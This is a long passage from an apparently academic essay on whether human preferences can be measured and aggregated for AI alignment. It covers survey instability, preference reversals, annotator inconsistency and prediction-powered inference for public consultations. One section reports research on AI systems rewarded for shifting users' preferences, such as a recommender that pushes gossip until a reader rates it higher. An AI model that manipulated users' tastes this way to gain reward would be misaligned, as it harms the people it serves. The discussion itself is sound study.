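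*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores based on comparisons, such as those annotators make between AI responses, are comparable only between items linked by such comparisons. If annotators compare poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, their choices can't establish whether they like a given poem more than a given recipe.

The way annotators judge also affects what their comparisons reveal. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) contrasts two models of how people compare short clips of behaviour. In the first, they add up the rewards in each clip, and in the second, they consider how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible. Under the first model, adding the same number to the reward for every step leaves all comparisons between clips of equal length unchanged, although it could determine whether a robot finishes quickly or delays. The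 second model doesn't have this problem. As the title suggests, researchers can also train annotators to judge in the way their model assumes.

*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains the result closest to the original dispute. If two people would leave exactly the same personal records but want different things, a method that uses only the records behaves identically for both. Its chances of being right about each of them add up to at most 100%, so it is wrong about at least one of them at least half the time. More records of the same kind do not change this limit. Asking the person directly, intervening in the situation, or having good reasons to rule out one of the possibilities can help.

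### What would settle the dispute in practice

No experiment can refute the theorem, but experiments could show how much it matters. Researchers could pay participants to pursue particular targets in tasks that involve temptation, delay and misleading odds, and hide those targets from the method being tested. The method would use some tasks to learn how people err, then infer their targets in others. If it inferred the targets correctly, and other plausible theories of error led to the same targets, the people who infer goals from choices would be right for tasks of that kind. If several theories predicted the choices equally well but implied different targets, critics of that approach would be right. The grid experiment showed that accuracy at predicting choices could not settle the question.

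An observer who sees a woman eating cake could test whether she wants to eat it by offering each morning to lock the cake away until the next day. If she likes cake and plans well, she would refuse. If she is weak-willed and knows it, she would accept. If she always chooses against her goals, she would refuse even though she wants the lock. The offer therefore separates the first two explanations only if the observer assumes that people choose more wisely in the morning than with cake in front of them. Most people would grant that assumption, and the observer can add evidence that depends on different ones. If she accepts the lock, says that she wants to eat less cake, and is still glad of the arrangement a month later, only a very strange theory of human planning would imply that she wanted the cake all along.

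## Whether a stable preference lies behind an answer

The lock on the cake is good evidence partly because the woman is still glad of it a month later. But people who answer the same question twice often contradict themselves, and some psychologists, economists and political scientists conclude that they had no preference until someone asked. Others think that most people do have preferences but surveys and experiments measure them badly. If the first group is right, a model that predicts votes accurately may be predicting little more than the effects of the questionnaire.

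### Answers from people with no opinion

In the late 1950s, researchers asked the same Americans the same policy questions up to three times over four years. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse reported that on a typical question only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had chosen a side by tossing a coin.

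Converse suspected that many respondents had no opinion and answered anyway. In the simplest version of his model, some people hold a fixed view and always give the same answer, while everyone else answers yes or no at random. If F is the share with a fixed view, then

share giving the same answer twice = F + (1 − F) / 2

because people who guess repeat themselves half the time. If 70% of the public gives the same answer twice, F is only 40%. The other 60% are guessing, and half of them match their earlier answer by luck. Converse's 13 in 20 would put F at 30%.

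Even after a third survey, some people with no view will have given the same answer every time by chance. If F, the share of people with a stable preference, is 40% and everyone else picks between two answers at random, 55% of people would give the same answer three times, and more than a quarter of those would have no view.

In Converse's data, where people answered the same questions three times at two-year intervals, their first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. A mixture of fixed views and guesses would produce this pattern, since guesses made two years apart are no more alike than guesses made four years apart. Gradual changes of mind would make answers less alike over time. If 15% of people switched sides every two years, 85% would give the same answer after two years but only about 75% after four.

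The model fitted almost perfectly on only one issue, the role of government and private business in areas like housing and electricity. Converse had picked it for the first test because it was abstract and little had happened to change anyone's mind. Fewer than 20% of the electorate seemed to hold a real view on it. The model fitted the other issues less well, which he attributed to a small group of people who had really changed sides.

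In Converse's account, most people have opinions on some political issues, but which issues varies from person to person. One person cares about race policy and knows little about foreign aid, while a neighbour is the other way round. People who brought up an issue themselves gave much steadier answers about it. This fits the deliberative poll in New Haven, where discussion barely changed opinions on the familiar airport dispute.

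### Preference reversals

People can also contradict themselves about things they have considered carefully. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered 173 students 12 pairs of bets and reported the results for six of them. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Each bet is worth about $3.95 on average.

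The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. No money was at stake. Someone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but most students did not:

| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
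| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

When students chose the safer of two bets, they put a higher price on the riskier one 83% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they put a higher price on the safer one only 6% of the time. Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and don't lower it enough to allow for the odds. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point, so the odds count for more.

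They repeated the experiment with 14 students who played the bets for real money, and 11 of them reversed at least once. In the transcript of one interview by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student three times chose a near-certain 400 points over a 31% chance of 1,600, but his final prices were 400 for the safer bet and 550 for the riskier one. A trader could sell him the riskier bet for 550 points, swap it for the safer one, which he prefers, and then buy the safer one from him for 400. The student would have lost 150 points and would own neither bet, and the trader could repeat the process.

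The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 and urged them to resolve such contradictions. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three did so only after hearing how a trader could exploit them. Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected their true feelings. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found reversals among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, so unfamiliarity with gambling can't be the whole explanation.

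### Constructed preferences

Slovic argued more broadly in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often have no complete ranking before they are asked a question. He thought they construct a preference while answering, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind. This would explain why people respond differently to the same treatment when it is described by its 90% survival rate rather than its 10% mortality rate. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler compared the idea to a baseball umpire who says that pitches are neither balls nor strikes until he calls them.

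A constructed preference differs from a non-attitude because it draws on concerns the person really has. An annotator may want chatbots to be fair and to give straight answers. When a chatbot declines to judge a celebrity's character, she may find the reply balanced on Monday and evasive on Friday, depending on which concern she thinks of first.

Many economists accept these findings but still believe that each person has consistent true preferences and that mistakes distort them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). A cafeteria customer might take cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. Even with perfect information and unlimited attention and self-control, he may still feel like eating whatever he sees first. He would then have made no reasoning error, so there would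 be nothing to correct and no way to say which choice shows his true preference.

This objection applies to reflective preferences as well as stated ones, because more reflection might not produce a single answer. It is most convincing for matters of taste, but the resident who was wrong about her mother's bus can correct her mistake without having a complete ranking of transport policies.

### How stable views can produce unstable answers

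The political scientist Christopher Achen reanalysed Converse's surveys in 1975 and blamed most of the instability on vague questions rather than vague voters. Suppose that everyone has a fixed view, but that misreadings and ambiguous wording lead each person to give the wrong answer 18.4% of the time. Two answers then match if both are right or both are wrong:

0.816² + 0.184² = 70%

Two surveys therefore can't distinguish a public in which 60% of people are guessing from one in which everybody has an opinion but sometimes gives the wrong answer by mistake. If the public is evenly divided, a third survey doesn't help, since 55% would give the same answer all three times in both cases. With a fourth survey, the share giving the same answer every time would be 47.5% if people are guessing and 44.5% if they are making errors.

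The same ambiguity affects newer data. In the study of life stories by Abdel Haq and colleagues, people repeated 74% of their choices four weeks later. This could mean that 48% of people had a fixed view and the rest guessed, or that everyone had a view but answered at random about 30% of the time.

Asking several questions about one issue separates these possibilities faster. Over ten questions, someone who guesses will give about five answers on each side, while someone with a fixed view who errs 18% of the time will give about eight on one side and two on the other. *The Strength of Issues* (Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder, 2008) averaged Americans' answers to many questions on the same issue and found their positions much more stable than single answers had suggested.

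This is good evidence that a single question measures opinion poorly, but not that everyone has an opinion. Suppose 40% of people have a fixed view on all ten questions in a survey and 60% guess every time. The correlation between two surveys would still rise from 0.4 for a single question to 0.87 for the average of ten, because the guessers' averages would fall near the middle both times. Researchers need to look at the whole distribution of averages to see whether people cluster in the middle or on two sides.

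Converse had anticipated the complaint about bad questions, arguing that people who cared about the issue gave steady answers to the same questions, so the wording could not be the only problem. Achen, however, found that traits such as education and political interest explained little of the error.

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott offered another defence, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people act on impulse in unfamiliar tasks, but that practice, feedback and real stakes help them discover what they want, and their choices then become stable. That year, James Cox and David Grether reported that preference reversals became much rarer when people traded bets in repeated auctions.

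But settled choices don't prove that people have discovered a stable preference. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2003) found that bids in repeated markets moved towards the prices people had just seen. If a student lowers her price for the riskier bet from 550 to 400 points, she may have learned what the bet is worth to her, or she may be copying other traders. Plott's conditions also rarely hold for AI annotators, who get almost no feedback on whether they would be happy with a chatbot trained on their ratings.

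### Tests that allow for noise

Studies of preference reversals usually compare the share of people who choose the safer bet with the share who value it more highly. Researchers take a difference between these shares as evidence against stable preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shares can differ even when preferences are stable, if one way of asking is noisier than the other.

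Suppose a lottery is worth exactly $12 to a woman, and researchers want to know whether she prefers it to a certain $14. They can ask her to state the lottery's value or to choose between the two. In each task she responds as if the lottery were worth $12 plus a random error, with a standard deviation of $2 when she states a value and $8 when she chooses. She values the lottery below $14 about 84% of the time but chooses the certain $14 only 60% of the time. If the certain sum is $10 instead, she values the lottery below it 16% of the time and chooses the certain sum 40% of the time. In the $10 case she appears more cautious when choosing, which is the usual finding, although her preference is the same in both tasks.

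In this example, both percentages are always on the same side of 50%. For a whole population, this holds if errors are symmetric and unrelated to preferences, and if preferences are spread symmetrically around their average. If researchers assume only that each person's errors are symmetric, the two percentages can differ by up to 50 percentage points even if preferences are stable. The table shows how often each test rejected stable preferences.

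| What stable preferences are assumed to imply | 323 earlier experiments | 424 newer experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 67% | 55% |
| Both shares on the same side of 50% | 20% | 12% |
| Shares at most 50 points apart | 3% | 0% |

In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, students chose the safer bet 51% of the time and priced it higher 12% of the time. Because 51% is so close to half, the same-side test can't rule out stable preferences. Perhaps most students preferred the riskier bet, priced the bets fairly accurately and chose almost at random. That would be a little surprising, since 65% of the students never described a preference as "slight", and the student in the transcript made the same choice three times.

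Passing such lenient tests is weak evidence of stability. In the newer experiments, the same people both made choices and stated values, so O'Donoghue and colleagues could run a stricter test. They assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves, then estimated the average preference implied by the choices and by the stated values. The two averages differed significantly in 77% or 82% of 84 groups of experiments, depending on the statistical method.

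The differences between choices and stated values had no overall direction. People tended to be more cautious in their choices when comparing a certain sum with a two-outcome lottery, and more cautious in their stated values when the lottery had three outcomes. Some of the rejections may also come from wrong assumptions. For example, stated values were not symmetrically distributed, with a median $2.77 above the average.

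These results support Slovic's view that the way of asking affects the preferences people express, but they undermine the standard account of how. People's preferences in the two tasks were also correlated, typically at 0.3 to 0.4 or higher. An organiser could reasonably ask in both ways and put more trust in conclusions that hold in both.

### Inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues apply the sceptics' argument to the ratings that developers use to train AI systems. They distinguish four types of response: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (such as a rating from someone who misread the text) and genuine preferences. They propose telling these apart by repeating the question later, changing the wording, changing the order of the responses, and comparing answers to different questions about the same value.

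An analysis of the PRISM dataset found 44 cases in which the same person rated identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The analysis classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference.

These proportions cover only cases selected for inconsistency, so they don't measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The classification also depends on the researchers' judgment about whether anyone could plausibly care about a greeting. PRISM participants often saw several replies side by side, and a greeting's score may have depended on the other replies shown.

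In the other dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various prompts. Three pairs of prompts made equivalent requests in different words, and in 17% of comparisons a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in other words. The average ratings of these two prompts differed by 15 points, so the wording affected the group's rating too. For a harmless pair about executives at Goldman Sachs, both averages were 6.2.

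Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure to decide which annotators to filter out. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme

inconsistency = variance of ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings

This formula never compares two answers to the same question. An annotator who rates every prompt 80 in half of the themes and 20 in the others has an inconsistency of 0. A second annotator rates prompts 80 if they ask for usable instructions and 20 if they don't. If half of the prompts in every theme do, his inconsistency is about 1, the same as if he had ignored the themes. Both annotators might repeat their ratings exactly a year later, but a filter on inconsistency would remove only the second.

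More inconsistent annotators also tended to rate prompts as less harmful (correlation −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unreliable ratings make the results too permissive. But if some of these annotators are judging each prompt on its details, filtering them out makes the results too strict. Age, education, politics and other traits barely predicted inconsistency, so a filter would not remove an obvious demographic group, though it could still remove people who share a point of view.

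The effects of filtering may also be smaller than they appear. Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering moves average ratings by 13.2 points, but in their detailed results, this figure is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. Dropping either half would move the overall average by half that gap, or 6.6 points.

The finding that filtering changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts comes from simulated panels of five annotators. Seventeen verdicts changed when the panels included only the more consistent half of annotators, and 11 changed when they included only the less consistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to count both groups of changes. Removing only the less consistent half would then have changed about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many of these changes come from inconsistency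 rather than from having fewer people to draw on.

Some filtering is surely justified, since a person who scores the same greeting 10 one time and 100 another adds little information. Developers could identify such people with repeated questions, give their ratings less weight instead of discarding them, and check whether this changes the average opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether any of these steps would produce better reward models.

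### Preferences that really change

If answers vary because of errors, a researcher should average them. If people have changed their minds, the average describes a mixture of old and new opinions, and the latest answers are better. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 how to separate the two with three equally spaced surveys. If r₁₂ is the correlation between answers in the first and second surveys, and so on, then

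reliability = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

Suppose the correlation is 0.54 between neighbouring surveys and 0.486 between the first and third. Reliability is then 0.6, and the correlation between people's true opinions in neighbouring surveys is 0.54/0.6 = 0.9, so most of the instability comes from error. If all three correlations are equal, as they roughly were in Converse's data, the formula attributes all the instability to error. But it counts guesses as errors, so it can't settle the dispute between Converse and Achen.

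AI systems can cause some of the change. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, and both their texts and their answers to a later survey shifted towards that side.

A developer who trains a system to satisfy its users may reward it for changing what satisfies them. Suppose a reader rates local news 6 and celebrity gossip 4, and a recommender shows her gossip until she rates it 9. Gossip is now 3 points better than news by her new preferences, but 2 points worse by her old ones. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare several rules for deciding which preferences should count, and find that each either allows undesirable influence or makes the system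 too cautious.

An experiment that randomly assigns some people to go without a recommender can measure how much the recommender changes people, but not whether the change is an improvement. A reader may be glad to have discovered gossip, but the recommender helped to form that judgment too.

### Norms for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue that preferences are often incomplete and changeable, and that people form them from deeper values and reasons. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects could agree on. A good doctor asks what her patients want, but she also has duties of honesty and confidentiality that don't depend on how a patient feels. A general-purpose assistant could have similar duties.

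This would help with some of the cases above. A norm against manipulating users' tastes would rule out the recommender's strategy without anyone having to decide whether the reader's old or new preferences count. A norm about dangerous instructions would cover both versions of the reactor request.

But finding out which norms people accept still means asking them, and their answers may be no more stable than their ratings of chatbots. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people readily endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. They also suspect that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" would get different levels of support. Norms also leave a lot undecided. For example, a duty of honesty doesn't determine whether a user wants two sentences or two pages. General-purpose chatbots have few established norms, and established norms can be bad, as when doctors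 thought it proper to hide a cancer diagnosis from the patient.

Supporters of the proposal can reply that a norm doesn't have to exist in people's heads before anyone asks about it. People can draft it, test it on difficult cases, object and revise it, much as they do with laws on which most voters had no opinion beforehand. This is a good answer to Slovic because it is consistent with his view that people construct their preferences, and the process is meant to give them better conditions for doing so. The authority of the norms then depends on who took part and how fair the process was to them.

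### Repeated, reworded and delayed questions

An organiser could find out which of these accounts applies by asking each participant some questions several times, with the wording and the delay varied at random. Each explanation predicts a different pattern for a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly:

| Explanation | Same wording after two weeks | New wording after two weeks | Same wording after a year |
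|---|---|---|---|
| No view | Half of answers match | Half match | Half match |
| Stable view with random errors | Most match | Most match | Most match |
| View constructed from the wording | Most match | Answers shift with the wording | Most match |
| Gradually changing view | Most match | Most match | Fewer match |

Real populations will contain all four kinds of people, so organisers need at least four answers per person, or several questions on each issue, to estimate the proportion of each kind. They also have to prevent people from remembering their earlier answers. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items with at least 20 others in between, preferably in a later session. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. This much repetition is enough to detect people who answer at random, but not the effects of wording or slow changes of mind.

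The new wording must ask for the same thing, which is a matter of judgment, so several people should check it before the survey.

A developer could use the results to decide how to treat a particular rating. Suppose a participant in a study like CoVal rates the criterion "covers both sides" 8 in May and rates a reworded version 7 in September. The developer then has some reason to treat balance as one of the participant's values. If the second rating is −3, the developer should ask the participant what changed before training a model on either number.

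## Whether accurate individual predictions give a faithful collective picture

A council usually needs totals, such as the share of residents, or of tenants, who support a car ban, rather than a prediction of how one resident would vote. Some researchers expect these totals to be more accurate than the individual predictions behind them, because errors in opposite directions cancel. Others find that errors on a given statement, or about a given group, mostly go in the same direction, so making more predictions does not cancel them.

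*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* describes how Remesh combines real and predicted votes to calculate each statement's approval rate, overall and within each group. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will*, the platform then looks for statements that bridge the groups. A statement with 65% approval in one group and 60% in the other ranks above one with 90% and 40%, because its lowest approval is higher. An error of 25 points in one group could change which statement counts as common ground.

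### Evidence that totals do better

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) used language models to fill in ballots on behalf of real voters, based on the voters' traits and survey answers. In one test, which used a vote in the Swiss town of Aarau on which local projects to fund, the models' ballots matched the real ones in only 6% of pairwise comparisons between projects. Yet under two rules designed to represent voters proportionally, the collective results matched about 70% of the time, averaged over the real vote and an earlier hypothetical one.

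This is decent evidence that a list of winners can stay accurate despite many errors in individual predictions. It is weaker evidence that predicted approval rates are accurate, because a project can win whether its support is 55% or 75%.

*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used choices by 267 Brazilian volunteers between pairs of policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. It tried to estimate each policy's win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won, from a small random sample of the volunteers. With 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, the estimates had a squared correlation of about 0.30 with the full group's win rates. Adding a language model's predictions for some of the other volunteers raised this to about 0.75. With 25% of the volunteers, adding predictions raised it by only 0.07 to 0.10.

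As with digital twins, however, the predicted figures can be wrong even when the correlation is high. All six models tested were also more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for those without.

### When errors cancel

Suppose 1,000 votes on a statement are missing, and 800 of them would be in favour. The table compares three ways of predicting them.

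| Predictor | Supporters predicted correctly | Opponents predicted correctly | Overall accuracy | Predicted approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 84% | 80% |
| B | 95% | 20% | 80% | 92% |
| Always "approve" | 100% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Predictor A mistakes 80 supporters for opponents and 80 opponents for supporters, so its total is exactly right. Predictor B mistakes 40 supporters for opponents and 160 opponents for supporters, so it overcounts support by 120 votes, or 12 percentage points, even though its accuracy is only 4 points lower than A's.

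Predictor A was also lucky. Let T be the true approval rate, a the share of supporters predicted correctly and b the share of opponents predicted correctly. Then

predicted approval = T × a + (1 − T) × (1 − b)

Kloos, Karch and colleagues (2023), in *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning*, point out that, for fixed a and b, the errors cancel at only one true rate:

T = (1 − b) / (2 − a − b)

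For predictor A this is 0.4/0.5, or 80%. If A were equally good at recognising supporters and opponents of a statement with 20% approval, it would predict 50%, so an unpopular proposal would look evenly contested.

More data doesn't remove this bias. Kloos and colleagues give the example of software that correctly classifies 98% of roofs with solar panels and 97% of roofs without them. It counts 125 houses with panels in a town where 100 of 1,000 have them, and 1,250 in a city where 1,000 of 10,000 do.

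An organiser who knows a and b can solve the first formula for T. For predictor B this gives (0.92 − 0.80)/0.15, the correct 80%. But the small denominator magnifies errors in a and b. If the organiser estimates that B recognises 25% of opponents when it recognises 20%, the answer becomes 85%. The method also assumes that a and b are the same for the new statement as for the data used to measure them.

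Some of the bias comes from rounding. A model might correctly estimate that each resident has an 80% chance of supporting a statement. Rounding each probability to the more likely vote gives 100% approval, while averaging the probabilities gives 80%. Organisers who need only totals should therefore use the unrounded probabilities.

### A benchmark of fourteen consultations

In September 2026, Lequeu and colleagues tested how well existing methods preserve the collective picture. They used seven consultations from Polis, three from Remesh and four from the civic platform Make.org, and kept only votes for or against. Besides collaborative filtering and latent-factor models, including STUMP, they tested three other approaches:

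- copying the participant's vote on the most similar statement, as measured by text embeddings
- a neural network that treats votes as positive or negative links between people and statements
- a language model that reads the participant's earlier votes, which they ran on only three consultations because the largest would have required about 250 million predictions

They measured individual predictions by balanced accuracy, the average of a and b. This is 75% for predictor A, 57.5% for B and 50% for always predicting approval. They then added measures of the collective picture.

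| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Approval rate hit ratio | Statements whose approval rate, after completion, lies within the 95% interval implied by the real votes / all statements |
| Consensus distortion | For each statement, the largest gap in any group between predicted and actual approval, averaged over statements |
| Community stability | (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance) |
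| Worst-group accuracy | The lowest balanced accuracy in any demographic group |
| Equalized odds ratio | The smaller of two ratios: lowest to highest a across groups, and lowest to highest 1 − b across groups |

For a statement with 20 votes in favour and 20 against, the interval used for the hit ratio runs from 35% to 65%. Community stability compares the clusters based on participants' real votes with those based on the completed matrix. Agreement between the two is the share of pairs of participants whom both clusterings put together or both keep apart.

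Measuring consensus distortion reveals a problem that equal accuracy across groups can hide. Suppose tenants support one statement and owners oppose it, while their positions are reversed on another. A model that predicts 50% support in both groups for both statements is equally inaccurate for both groups, so it looks fair, but its predictions don't show that the groups disagree.

Balanced accuracy was a poor guide to the collective measures. It explained 5% of the variation in the hit ratio, 13% in consensus distortion between political groups and 14% in community stability. The neural network had the highest balanced accuracy but ranked fifth on the hit ratio and community stability and sixth on consensus distortion. Collaborative filtering was also accurate but did worst on most of the other measures. Models based on STUMP offered the best compromise.

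Lequeu and colleagues judged that no method performed well enough for democratic use. None produced statistically credible approval rates for 95% of statements in any consultation. The lowest average consensus distortion was 21.7 percentage points, and the best average community stability was 0.23, where 1 means identical clusters.

In three consultations, Lequeu and colleagues also varied how many votes per participant the models could use, from one to all available. With more votes, balanced accuracy improved, including for the worst-served group, and consensus distortion fell. The hit ratio, the equalized odds ratio and community stability hardly changed, so asking participants for more votes may not improve them.

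### How far to trust the measures

The hit ratio is computed as if the people who voted on a statement were a fair sample of all participants. They may not be, because Polis gives some statements priority and lets people leave whenever they like, as Gelauff documents. Suppose half the participants are cyclists, 80% of whom support the car ban, and half are drivers, 20% of whom do. True approval is 50%. If cyclists cast 80 of the 100 votes on the ban, approval among those votes is 68%, with an interval from 58% to 76%. A model that corrects for the shortage of drivers and predicts 50% then scores worse than one that repeats the biased 68%, because only 68% falls inside the interval and counts as a hit.

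A method could achieve a hit ratio of nearly 100% without using any information about individual participants, by filling each statement's empty cells at random in proportion to its real votes. The hit ratio is therefore most useful alongside other measures, and in consultations where participants were shown statements at random.

The figure of 21.7 points for consensus distortion could also considerably overstate the errors in a full matrix, because it comes from only the 15% of votes that the researchers hid from the models. In the German tax consultation, that is about 97 votes per statement, or about 32 per group if three equally large groups cast them. With so few votes, errors don't cancel completely, and the measure counts only the group with the largest error. Even an unbiased predictor that correctly identified 75% of supporters and 75% of opponents on an evenly divided question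 would therefore show an average distortion of about 12 points. The other two consultations with demographic data averaged less than one hidden vote per statement.

The low percentages of explained variation also don't prove that better predictions would leave a particular consultation's results just as distorted, because they pool results from consultations of very different sizes. Whatever the quality of the model, a prediction falls within the wide interval for a statement with 34 votes more easily than within the narrow interval for one with 648.

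These problems affect the size of the distortion more than the main conclusion. An organiser who knows only that a model predicts 80% of votes correctly can't tell whether it resembles predictor A or predictor B. To find out, they need answers from people the platform has chosen at random.

### Correcting predictions with a few real answers

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to use such answers. The method adapts an older technique from survey statistics, and works as follows:

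1. Predict everyone's answer and take the average.
2. Ask a random sample of people the question.
3. For each person in the sample, subtract the predicted answer from the real one.
4. Add the average of these differences to the average from step 1.

Suppose predictor B's results hold for the whole city of 200,000, so that it predicts 92% approval when the truth is 80%. The council asks 100 random residents and compares their answers with B's predictions for them. On average, those predictions will be 12 points too high, and subtracting 12 from 92 gives the true 80%. The corrected estimate has no systematic bias, however bad the predictor is, provided that the sample is random and the predictor did not learn from the sampled residents' answers.

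Removing the bias doesn't guarantee a more precise estimate. With 100 answers and no predictions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4.0 points. With predictor B, the difference between the real and predicted answer is 1 for 4% of residents, −1 for 16% and 0 for the rest. Its variance is 0.20 − 0.12² = 0.186, so the standard error is √(0.186/100), or 4.3 points, and the council would have had a more precise estimate without the predictions. Even predictor A, which is 84% accurate, gives a standard error of 4.0 points, the same as using no predictions.

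The reason lies in the variance of the differences:

Var(real − predicted) = Var(real) + Var(predicted) − 2 × Cov(real, predicted)

Var(real − predicted) is smaller than Var(real) only if the covariance is more than half of Var(predicted). For yes-or-no votes, that means real support must be more than 50 percentage points higher among predicted supporters than among predicted opponents. For predictor A, the figures are 90% and 40%, a gap of 50 points, so the two variances are equal. For B, they are 83% and 50%, a gap of only 33 points, so Var(real − predicted) is larger.

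Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, avoid the loss by giving the predictions a weight, λ:

estimate = average real answer in the sample + λ × (average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the sample)

If the sample happens to contain too many predicted supporters, the second term lowers the estimate. A weight of 0 ignores the predictions, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The variance to minimise is now

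Var(real) − 2λ × Cov(real, predicted) + λ² × Var(predicted)

which is lowest when λ = Cov(real, predicted)/Var(predicted). For yes-or-no votes, this is simply the gap in real support between predicted supporters and predicted opponents, so the best weight is 0.50 for predictor A and 0.33 for B. If r is the correlation between real and predicted answers, the sample is then worth n/(1 − r²) respondents. Predictor A, with a correlation of 0.5, makes 100 people worth 133 and cuts the standard error to 3.5 points. Predictor B, with a correlation of 0.22, makes them worth 105.

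In practice the organiser has to estimate the weight from the same few answers. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove in *No Free Lunch* that this can add more error than the predictions remove. For normally distributed data, the predictions help only if their correlation with the real answers exceeds 1/√(n − 2). This threshold is 0.10 for 100 respondents and 0.24 for 20, so as a rough guide predictor B would help with the larger sample and hurt with the smaller one. The usual confidence intervals can also be too narrow. In one test with 20 real measurements, they contained the true value only 87% of the time. Choosing the weight on one half of the sample and applying it to the other, then swapping the halves, largely corrects the intervals but raises the required correlation to 0.14 for 100 respondents.

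### How much the correction gains

The gains for real surveys are modest. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, using census data on many more people. Using models trained on survey answers had the same effect as adding about 7% to 12% more respondents, and language models added less. The gains were generally larger for questions about health than for questions about opinions. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's answers, which would be equivalent to adding about 4% more respondents.

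*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) reports that as few as 100 human responses can bring the bias of simulated results below 5%. But a random sample of 100 people has no such bias, so the simulated responses are worth adding only if they make the estimate more precise than those 100 answers alone.

Correcting all 500 of the city's statements with 100 random answers each would also take 50,000 votes, more than twice as many as the whole consultation collected. The council could instead correct the 20 statements it is most likely to act on, by having each of the 1,000 participants vote on two of them, assigned at random. This would make those results accurate for participants, but not for residents who never took part.

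Each group needs its own correction. If a model overestimates support among drivers by 20 points and underestimates it by 20 points among an equal number of cyclists, the overall correction is zero and both group figures remain wrong. The method also corrects averages, not individual votes, so it can't correct errors in a map of opinion groups drawn from a completed matrix.

In a consultation, the model usually learns from the same votes that the organiser would use to correct it. It tends to fit those votes better than others, so its errors look too small. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) adapts the correction to this situation. The organiser can divide the votes into parts, train a model on all but one, measure its errors on the part left out, and repeat for each part.

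### What a trustworthy result would report

An organiser who publishes predicted totals should report how many real votes are behind each total and how the platform decided who saw each statement. Readers also need the model's accuracy for supporters and opponents separately, within each group whose approval the organiser reports. These accuracy figures should come from randomly assigned votes that the model was not trained on.

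Statements that the organiser picks for their high predicted approval need new votes before publication. If the model's errors vary from statement to statement, the highest predictions will include a disproportionate number of overestimates, even if the model is right on average.

For the car ban, the council might report that 52 of 100 randomly assigned participants were in favour. Its model predicted 60% support among all 1,000 participants and 64% among those 100, and the weight was 0.5. The corrected estimate is 52 + 0.5 × (60 − 64) = 50%, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so the council does not yet know whether a majority supports the ban. The model's 60% alone would have suggested a comfortable majority.

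## Whether individual preferences determine a collective one

If a collective preference is a quantity to estimate, like average income, then a council that knows exactly how all 200,000 residents rank every plan for the city centre also knows the city's collective preference. This view is easy to defend for a yes-or-no question such as the car ban, because the share of residents who support the ban is the same however anyone counts it. Social choice theorists, who study how groups can combine their members' preferences, argue that with three or more options the collective preference also depends on the aggregation rule, the procedure that turns individual preferences into a collective ranking or choice. Reasonable rules can produce different winners from the same complete data, and learning more about the residents' rankings won't show which rule is right.

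### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

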